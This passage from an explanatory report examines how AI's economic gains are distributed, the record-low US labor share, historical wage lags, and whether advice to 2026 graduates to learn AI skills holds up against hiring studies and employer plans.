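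The 15 graduates the agency would have hired get nothing in any of these cases, unless they find other work or buy advertising.

AI companies don't seem to be getting the largest share of the gains yet. In the study of firms' AI spending based on Ramp's payment records, even the heavy spenders paid only about $34 a month per employee. That is about $400 a year, less than 1 percent of a $60,000 salary. If AI replaces even a small part of an employee's work at that price, most of the benefit goes to the employer or its customers.

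### How the gains could become concentrated

AI companies could later charge much more if only a few of them survive. Barr cites the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who argue that AI has features that have favored large companies in the past. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so a company with a billion users spends far less per user on training than one with a million. A larger company also has more data and computing power to improve its next model. Barr adds that AI can help develop better AI, which could let the leading companies pull further ahead. He presents this only as a possibility.

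If a few companies did win, most of the profits would go to people who are already rich. By Barr's figures, the bottom half of US households hold less than 3 percent of the country's wealth, while the top tenth hold 59 percent and the top thousandth hold 15 percent. If AI added $1 trillion to household wealth, and the country's roughly 130 million households shared it in proportion to what they already own, those in the top tenth would gain an average of about $45,000 each and those in the bottom half less than $500. The actual gap would probably be wider, because these figures include homes, which more people own than shares. Few new graduates own much, although many will build up savings later.

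A few specialists who weren't already rich can also become very rich. Guggenheim wrote in a Washington Post newsletter in July that the employees of OpenAI and Anthropic include many "soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires" (people worth at least $10 million). He said they were looking for ways to give some of the money away.

AI could weaken beginners' position when they negotiate pay. Suppose a graduate asks for $60,000, and the employer's best alternative is another graduate who wants $58,000. The first graduate can expect an offer of about $58,000. If AI and a little of a senior employee's time could do the same work for $45,000, the employer would have no reason to offer much more than that. The graduate would then lose about $13,000 a year, even if the employer never bought the software. This does not seem to have happened on a large scale, since the payroll study found little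 difference in pay between jobs with high and low AI exposure. Beginners in exposed jobs have mainly faced fewer openings.

### Workers' share of national income

The labor share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. Most of the rest goes to profits, rent and interest. The labor share fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income earned from production in the US, in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) attributes the figure to the Commerce Department. At that rate, 2026 would be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers received less than half. Profits reached a record share in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

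Many news reports instead give a figure of 52.8 percent, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. This figure covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work, which the Commerce Department's figure leaves out. Most of the difference between the two figures comes from these definitions, so workers did not lose three percentage points of national income in a single summer.

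The bureau's series is more useful for judging AI's effect because economists have studied its long decline in detail. The decade averages in this table come from Scheid (2026), *Labor share of economic growth hits new low*, and the figure for 2000 comes from Crosby (2026), *A new low for American workers*. The peak and early 2026 figures come from Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*.

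| Period | Labor share |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1960 (the peak) | 66.2% |
| 1980s average | 62.4% |
| 1990s average | 61.7% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| Average from 2020 to mid-2026 | 55.5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

The labor share can fall while pay is rising. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, Jared Bernstein, an economist who advised President Biden, explains that the percentage change in the labor share is roughly the growth in pay, minus inflation, minus the growth in productivity (output per hour of work). If pay rises by 3 percent, prices by 2.5 percent and productivity by 2 percent, the labor share falls by about 1.5 percent, for example from 54 percent of income to 53.2 percent. Workers can then buy slightly more than before, but most of the extra output goes to others.

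Bernstein also quotes the journalist Greg Ip, who wrote that hourly wages had risen 3 percent after inflation since the end of 2019, while profits had risen 50 percent. The contrast is a little unfair, because total profits grow with the economy and an hourly wage doesn't have to. Still, a 3 percent raise over more than six years is very small.

Crosby reports that corporate profits grew by $400.9 billion, or 9 percent, in the second quarter of 2026, which implies total profits of about $4.9 trillion a year. That total covers all US corporations, including AI companies, banks, supermarkets, and oil companies at a time when oil prices were pushing up inflation.

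The labor share also doesn't measure how evenly pay is divided among workers. If an AI company pays one researcher $10 million and other employers leave 100 entry-level jobs unfilled at $60,000 each, total pay rises by $4 million. The labor share could then rise even though far fewer people benefit.

### How much of the fall is due to AI?

AI can account for only a small part of the decline in the labor share since 2000. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) puts the share 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level. That figure doesn't include the second quarter, when the share fell another 0.9 points, bringing the total drop to about 2.5. AI can't have caused all of that drop, because ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, but even if it had, it would be responsible for less than a quarter of the roughly 11-point decline since early 2000.

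Part of the decline may not be a loss to workers. Bernstein cites research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who attribute about a third of the decline to business owners changing how they report their income to save tax. A doctor who owns a clinic might stop taking a $400,000 salary and instead take $200,000 in salary and $200,000 in profit. The doctor does the same work for the same money, but the official figures show $200,000 moving from labor to profit.

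Economists at the New York Fed compared the labor share's post-pandemic fall with earlier ones. Before 2000, the labor share usually rose in a recession, fell during the recovery, and rose again later as employers competed for workers. The pattern since the pandemic has been similar so far, except that the later rise hasn't come, and it never really came after the recessions of 2001 and 2008 either.

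They also checked whether the economy had shifted toward industries that spend less of their income on workers. Highly automated factories spend a smaller part of their income on staff than hospitals and schools do, so workers' share of national income can fall just because factories grow faster. This shift explained little or none of the fall between 2019 and 2024, which happened because companies within the same industries paid out less of their income to workers. That counts against blaming the growth of AI companies for the fall up to 2024, but the data end before the largest spending on data centers.

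Gregory Daco, the chief economist at EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg (2026) for *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that the productivity gains behind the gap between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom. Roytburg attributes those gains to a decade of ordinary automation, investment in equipment, and companies cutting back after hiring too many people. Daco doesn't think the decline in workers' share of income will stop by itself, and he said the share could fall below 50 percent.

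Other economists give AI more of the blame. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, told Scheid that companies are investing huge sums in AI and data storage, and that the returns are "going largely to shareholders, not workers." James Knightley of the bank ING said AI had raised productivity enough for many firms to delay or reduce hiring. Both explanations are plausible for 2025 and 2026, but neither economist estimated how much of the decline AI had caused. Inflation is a simpler explanation for the sharp drop in the spring of 2026. Roytburg reports that pay rose 2.6 percent in the second quarter, but Daco considered this flat or slightly negative after the rise in oil prices.

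AI's effect on wealth is easier to see. Phillips writes that AI has pushed share prices and corporate profits sharply higher. Bernstein makes the same point about shares and says the bottom half of Americans own none. He exaggerates slightly, because some of them have retirement accounts, but they own very little. The evidence therefore supports Gill's remark about billionaires well as a description of who has gained most from AI so far. It is much less certain that workers have become poorer as a result.

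### Why the gains might spread

In the most optimistic of Barr's scenarios, competition makes AI cheap and available everywhere. Someone with a good business idea but no training in accounting or programming could then start a company without raising money to hire specialists. People who can't afford a human tutor could use an AI one. If many companies can buy the same tools, competition between them should also lower prices, as in the example of the marketing agency, which helps people who own no shares.

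So far, the AI market looks more competitive than monopolistic. In a speech at Yale in November, the Fed's Barr said competition had kept access to AI relatively broad, according to IANS's *US: Fed's Barr warns AI could widen wealth gap* (2026). He also said there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers and some evidence that AI was creating demand and jobs. But he warned of possible "serious short-term disruptions" and said there were already signs of AI replacing labor in some sectors, especially that of younger and less experienced workers, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

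AI may also help weaker workers catch up. Barr describes an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang in which college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, then did a second round with AI. On average, AI cut the time they needed by 40 percent and raised the quality of their work by 18 percent. Those who had done worst without it improved the most. This is encouraging for beginners who already have jobs, but for those still looking, it matters more whether employers respond by hiring more beginners or by deciding they need fewer people.

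Barr also says AI could create occupations that nobody has imagined yet, as earlier technologies did. This general point is more convincing than his example, an estimate that 12 million Americans, or about one worker in 14, earn a living as full-time social media influencers. The estimate comes from a LinkedIn article and is hard to believe. His comparison with spreadsheets is better. Spreadsheets took over the simplest parts of accounting, and accountants became more productive without disappearing.

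Some workers outside AI companies are already benefiting. Roytburg writes that data centers have kept construction and manufacturing busy, and that a manager in Chicago told the Federal Reserve the industry would otherwise be in recession. But these jobs mostly suit electricians and builders, and many end when the building is finished. Much of the money also leaves the country. Net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual pace of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023.

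Erik Brynjolfsson, David Deming and Anders Humlum disagree about how much AI has hurt beginners so far, but they are optimistic about its long-term effects. Humlum told Gaines that most students he talks to think, in effect, that the technology is "screwing them over," which he called "a very premature conclusion." He expects AI to help workers more than it hurts them. Deming thinks it will be a force for good on balance, but that getting there will be "very bumpy and messy."

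An overall gain can still leave most people worse off. If ten people each gain $50,000 and 90 people each lose $2,000, the group is $320,000 richer. Humlum's forecast is more reassuring because it is about workers and not just the economy. But workers as a group could also gain while people starting their careers lose.

### The economists' open letter

All three economists also signed a much less calm open letter. Brynjolfsson organized it with Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, and they released it on July 13 with more than 200 signatures, 16 of them from Nobel laureates, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatories wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." They thought this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. The risks and opportunities they named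 include "large-scale job displacement" and "major gains in living standards," according to an Associated Press story in Newsday.

Within days, almost 2,000 people had signed. Axios reported that Eric Schmidt was one of them, signing about two months after Arizona's graduates booed him. Others ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, and some worked at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

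People with such different views could all sign the statement because it is short and cautious. They agreed on what AI might do and on the need to prepare for it, so the number of signatures is not evidence that mass unemployment is likely. In their own comments, the organizers said more about who would benefit. Agrawal said it was not predetermined whether AI would raise living standards broadly or "severely" concentrate wealth. Brynjolfsson wants AI to create prosperity "for the many, not just the few," and thinks this will require designing it to complement people rather than imitate them.

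### Wages in the Industrial Revolution

Gloria Caulfield called AI "the next industrial revolution," and the economists made a similar comparison. The original one eventually made British workers much richer, but it took a long time. The economic historian Robert Allen, in *Engels' Pause* (2009), named the delay after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in the 1840s. Allen's estimates for Britain, with wages adjusted for prices, are:

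| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Over the whole 120 years, output per worker rose to about 2.8 times its original level and wages to about 2.5 times, so workers eventually got most of the benefit. But wages grew by only about 0.2 percent a year in the first 60 years, so someone who started work in 1780 would have been dead or very old before the faster growth began.

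Historians still argue about how long the delay lasted. Gregory Clark, using different price data, estimated larger early gains for workers, and Allen disputed his figures. Wars with France and a fast-growing population also held back living standards, so machines were not the only reason wages lagged.

In Allen's explanation, the new technology made capital such as mills and machines more valuable, which raised profits. Owners reinvested those profits, and eventually there was so much equipment for each worker that wages rose too. AI companies and their investors are also putting enormous sums into new equipment, but it isn't clear that this will raise wages in the same way. A new cotton mill needed hundreds of workers, while a data center needs very few. The investment could still make people more valuable to employers if AI helps them do their jobs, but it could reduce demand for workers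 if AI does the jobs instead.

More recent history is somewhat more encouraging. Roytburg writes that a few technology companies also took the early gains from computers in the 1990s, but cheaper software soon raised productivity elsewhere, and wages then rose. Workers today also have the vote, unemployment insurance and a legal right to form unions, which most British factory workers lacked in 1800.

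Korinek thinks societies may have only a few years to adapt to AI, whereas they had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers. Faster change could raise wages sooner, but would also leave people less time to retrain. If wages took six years to rise instead of 60, the delay would be short by historical standards, but the class of 2026 would be close to 30 when it ended.

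## Was the speakers' advice to take up AI sound?

For most graduates, learning to use AI was sensible advice. It takes little time, and some employers now require it. But experiments have produced differing estimates of how much AI skills improve the chance of getting an interview, and a graduate who learns these skills doesn't increase the number of entry-level jobs.

### The argument for taking up AI

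Chris Malachowsky, who co-founded Nvidia with Jensen Huang, told University of Florida graduates that spring to forget the "noise" and said they were "not entering this next era as bystanders," according to Semafor. His message was close to those of Schmidt, Borchetta and Huang, and their shared argument is better than the clips suggest. Companies will adopt AI whether or not a particular graduate approves, so refusing to learn it protects nobody's job and leaves the graduate competing with people who use it well. Those who understand the technology will also have more influence over how companies and governments use it. A graduate could accept this and still think AI is bad for beginners as a group.

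Schmidt, Huang and Malachowsky have all made fortunes at companies that profit from AI, which is a reason to check their advice but doesn't make it wrong.

Workplace experiments support the claim that using AI makes beginners better at their jobs. Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* describes several. In one, less experienced customer support agents resolved 30 percent more issues per hour with AI, while the most experienced agents became only slightly faster and their work got slightly worse. In another, consultants who had initially done worse improved the quality of their work by about 43 percent. All these people already had jobs, so the experiments don't show whether learning to use AI helps graduates get hired.

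Huang also told his audience that no generation had entered the world with "more powerful tools — or greater opportunities," according to Leib's *Your Career Starts at the Beginning of the AI Revolution*. He was right about the tools, but his claim about opportunities is hard to reconcile with the lowest hiring rate in more than a decade.

### Do employers reward AI skills?

Some employers say they hire for AI skills. Chris Peterson, chief executive of the consumer products company Newell Brands, told Semafor that the company had stopped hiring people who aren't "AI-proficient or AI-fluent." How strict that rule is depends on how the company tests applicants, since anyone can claim AI fluency on a résumé.

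Researchers have tested whether that line helps. For *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) recruited 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in the UK and the US. Participants saw pairs of invented résumés, 22,195 pairs in all, and chose which applicant they would rather interview. The researchers assigned the AI skills at random, so applicants who listed them were no more talented on average than those who didn't. If recruiters didn't care about AI skills, they would choose the applicant with those skills 50 percent of the time.

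AI skills raised an applicant's chances by about 8 to 15 percentage points overall, but the benefit depended on the job:

| Job | Chance of an interview with AI skills | Recruiters positive about AI skills | Recruiters negative about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 60–72% | 73% | 22% |
| Office assistant | 55–60% | 70% | 25% |
| Graphic designer | About 50–62% | 49% | 44% |

The ranges cover different kinds of proof, from the applicant's own word to a certificate from a university or a technology company. A certificate usually added little to the applicant's own word, so applicants could get most of the benefit for free. Recruiters who used AI at least weekly rewarded AI skills more than those who rarely used it.

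Graphic designers who simply said they had AI skills gained almost nothing. The graduates who booed Caulfield had studied arts and communication, so some were probably entering fields where the speakers' advice helps least.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about beginners than its headline result suggests. The younger applicants on the invented résumés were about 32 and had three to five years of experience. The recruiters had nothing at stake, because nobody would be hired. Microsoft, which sells AI, funded the research.

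Studies that sent applications to real employers had mixed results. Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025), in *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, applied to 1,185 advertised jobs in the UK and randomly added advanced AI qualifications to some of the résumés. Overall, the qualifications had no statistically significant effect on whether employers called back, though they did help in engineering and marketing. The experiment was run in 2021, before ChatGPT, when fewer employers would have cared about AI skills. It was also too small to detect a modest benefit. If one résumé in ten got a call, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups would be about plus or minus 3.4 percentage points.

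Nick Drydakis, an economist at Anglia Ruskin University, got a more encouraging result. He sent the real résumés of four economics students to more than 1,300 British firms, according to IZA's *AI capital boosts employment prospects for economics graduates* (2024). Applicants who had studied AI in business were far more likely to get an interview and received higher wage offers, Higher Ed Dive reported. Drydakis matched the applications carefully, but there were only four students, so other differences between them could have affected the results.

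The evidence on pay is no clearer. Stephany and colleagues cite research showing that job advertisements requiring AI skills offer about 20 percent higher pay than comparable ones. Some of those employers probably want people who can build AI systems, which is much harder than using a chatbot. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers' use of chatbots had led to almost no increase in pay, according to Workplace Insight's *Meh. Generative AI in the workplace is delivering modest returns*. Their data cover only 2023 and 2024, so the findings can't show what the latest tools are worth, but they suggest that workers can become more productive without earning more.

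### Knowing the tool and knowing the field

Wharton professor Peter Cappelli told Lichtenberg it was a myth that people need "AI skills" to use a language model, because using one takes almost no skill. But getting a professional result still takes some knowledge of the subject. Someone who uses AI for a statistical analysis, for example, has to know some statistics, though less than before.

Employers seem to agree that judgment matters more than operating the software. IBM (2026) surveyed 1,500 heads of human resources worldwide, and 71 percent said the most essential skill was the ability to supervise, check and override what AI produces. Among 8,800 employees in a companion survey, only 29 percent ranked judgment as important. A beginner can't override a bad analysis without knowing why it is bad. IBM sells AI and advice on using it, but the finding that employers value judgment doesn't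 obviously help its sales.

Recruiters may still reward AI skills on a résumé even if Cappelli is right that they hardly count as skills. A résumé doesn't show how well someone would use the software, so recruiters may treat a mention of AI as a sign that the applicant keeps up with the field. Graduates would probably benefit from spending a few days learning the tools and much longer learning their subject.

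The phrase "collaborate with AI" puzzled Sami Wargo, but the London advertising agency Catalyst offers an example of what it can mean in a field she studied. AI tools there do research, gather data and write first drafts of copy, according to International Business Times' *AI Is Reshaping The Entry-Level Job Market* (2026). The agency's founder, Tobias Green, said junior staff increasingly need to know how to work with AI and improve what it produces. Wargo could learn to generate a draft in an afternoon, but learning to judge whether it would sell a client's product would take longer.

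At Catalyst, one junior employee now handles five client accounts, work that used to require several people. Learning to use AI, as the speakers advised, may help a graduate get that job, but it doesn't restore the other jobs.

### An advantage that fades

Recruiters in Stephany and colleagues' experiment chose between two applicants, so AI skills could help one only at the other's expense. If recruiters chose the applicant with AI skills 62 percent of the time, that applicant's chance should fall back to 50 percent when both have the same skills. More than half of college students already use AI for coursework every week, so ordinary experience with a chatbot won't distinguish a graduate for long.

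Each applicant still has reason to follow the advice, but a speaker who gives it to thousands of graduates is partly telling them how to get ahead of one another.

Freelance work may show where this leads. UX Tigers describes a University of California, Los Angeles study of 2.26 million contracts, in which clients gave less weight to skills, credentials and reputation in occupations exposed to AI. This could help people with no track record get work, but it would also make a new degree or certificate less valuable.

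Polished applications could even lead employers to hire less capable people. The State of AI cites Jesse Silbert's model of a job market where AI makes good writing effortless. In it, the most capable fifth of workers were hired 19 percent less often than before, and the least capable fifth 14 percent more often. These figures are simulated, so the effect on real hiring could be smaller or larger.

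Applicants also have to be careful about how they show that they use AI. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in which reviewers read the same AI-assisted résumé under a man's name and a woman's. They were twice as likely to doubt the woman's competence. One reviewer wrote that the woman couldn't even write a résumé herself, while another said the man had just needed a bit of help. Stephany and colleagues found no such difference between men and women when applicants listed AI among their skills. It is probably safer for applicants to describe work they have done with AI and avoid submitting a résumé that reads as if AI wrote it.

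### Did college rules leave graduates unprepared?

Wargo and Olivia Malone had reason to be annoyed by the speakers' advice, because their colleges had discouraged or banned AI in their classes. But if Cappelli is right, the bans did less damage than Wargo feared, because she could learn the software quickly after graduation.

The bans may even have protected skills that employers want. In IBM's survey, 60 percent of employees worried that AI was eroding their skills, and three quarters of those, or about 45 percent of all employees surveyed, said it had already begun. They most often mentioned critical thinking. People are poor judges of their own decline, so these answers may be unreliable, but a student who has never written an argument without help would have trouble noticing when an AI's argument is weak.

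Colleges have changed their policies in both directions. Princeton has introduced supervised exams, while Arizona State is working with OpenAI. A college could combine the two approaches by banning AI in an introductory statistics course and having students use it in a later one, where they would know enough to find its mistakes. The later course would also give them a finished project to show employers, which they wouldn't have under a blanket ban. A single module on AI was enough to set Drydakis's applicants apart.

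### How much can a new employee shape AI?

Schmidt's advice to help shape AI is hardest to follow for people in their first jobs. A junior analyst doesn't choose the bank's software or decide how many analysts it hires. In IBM's survey, 43 percent of employees said they got the blame when something went wrong with AI. Where the head of human resources at least shared responsibility for choosing which decisions people should make, 76 percent felt safe questioning or overriding AI, compared with 43 percent where human resources only gave advice. A beginner's influence seems to depend heavily on the employer.

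Graduates can also shape AI, including by restricting it, as voters, union members or public officials, and Schmidt mentioned legislatures. Maggie Simmons, the Denver student who objected to AI taking jobs "especially without regulation," could follow his advice by campaigning for regulation, without ever using AI at work.

### What employers are changing

Only employers can create more openings, and IBM has made the best-known promise to do so. It plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the US in 2026, according to IBM's *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs*. Nickle LaMoreaux, its head of human resources, gave a financial reason in Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026). A company that stops hiring beginners may later have to poach mid-level staff from competitors at 30 percent above their normal pay, and those hires would still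 have to learn how the company works.

LaMoreaux acknowledged that AI could do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier, so IBM has rewritten them. A new developer used to spend 34 hours a week coding, but now also works with clients, on marketing or on new products. According to *IBM is tripling the number of Gen Z entry-level jobs* (Fore, 2026), junior human resources staff no longer answer every question themselves, but step in when a chatbot can't resolve one.

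It is hard to tell how much this will help the class of 2026, because IBM doesn't seem to have published the number it was tripling or how many people it has hired since. IBM also counts people changing careers or returning to work as entry-level hires, so its hiring of graduates could grow by less than the total.

IBM's recent record is also a reason for caution. In October 2025 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said the company would probably hire more people out of college over the next year than in the past few years. About a week later, IBM announced thousands of job cuts. A spokesperson told Fortune that the cuts and new hiring would leave its US headcount roughly flat. Hiring beginners while cutting other staff could still help graduates, but it would not be the expansion that "tripling" suggests.

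Other companies have announced smaller increases. Dropbox planned to expand its internship and graduate programs by 25 percent, Fore reported, and IBM says the consulting firm McKinsey planned 12 percent more hiring in North America. But Fore also cites a Korn Ferry report in which 37 percent of organizations planned to replace early-career roles with AI. International Business Times describes a UK survey of 1,500 business leaders in which 19 percent had cut entry-level recruitment, and 42 percent of those linked the cut to AI. About 8 percent of all the businesses had therefore made cuts they linked to AI, while 76 percent said economic uncertainty had made recruitment or training harder.

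Some employers are redesigning junior work to favor people who can question an answer over those who can produce one quickly, though without promising to hire more people. Semafor reported that KPMG will decide which interns from its pilot program to hire based partly on their critical thinking, and that Citadel Securities is making its first-year program less tied to particular roles.

Matt Beane, who studies technology management at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has a more detailed method, which he sells through his company SkillBench. According to IBM, he divides a team's work into small tasks and rates each one by how much AI speeds it up and how much a person learns from doing it. The employer then automates the tasks that teach little and has people keep doing those that teach a lot. Keeping those tasks for people would slow some work now but make staff more capable later.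 A company under pressure to cut costs may not accept the delay, especially if those employees might leave.

### Should graduates choose other work?

IBM's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, suggested that graduates go where the jobs are. He told Semafor that someone who can level a cement floor could earn $260,000 working on data centers. That is far more than most people in the trade earn, and the work is physically hard and often temporary. But employers do need workers. In June, Fortune reported that Meta had committed $115 million to ease a shortage of skilled tradespeople by offering a five-week course and a guaranteed job.

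Nursing, therapy and civil engineering also still had openings, but graduates in other subjects would usually have to retrain. Civil engineers usually need an engineering degree, and most therapists need a graduate degree. Nursing is quicker, since people who already have a degree can often qualify in 12 to 18 months. For a graduate earning $40,000 a year, an 18-month course that costs $50,000 would also mean giving up $60,000 in pay. If nursing then paid $75,000, the extra $35,000 a year would cover the $110,000 in just over three years. Someone without a job would give up less pay, but would still have to pay for the course and want to be a nurse.

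Advice to switch fields is more useful to an 18-year-old than to a new graduate, but it can be out of date by the time the student graduates, as it was for many who chose computer science. Demand for nurses will probably be steadier because people need care even in a recession, but no field can employ everyone who is worried about AI.

Some graduates are trying to create their own jobs. Theodore Skondras, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied to the startup program Y Combinator with a project to make payments between AI agents more trustworthy. According to Semafor, the number of LinkedIn users who call themselves founders has tripled since 2022, though people can add that title before their business earns any money. A successful startup can hire other graduates, so founding one is one way that taking up AI could add jobs instead of just changing who gets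 them.

Many graduates may find it easier to change industries than occupations. A finance graduate who can't get into a bank could look for an analyst's job in health care or education, where young people in AI-exposed jobs have fared better. Employers there often pay less than banks, but the move doesn't require a second degree.
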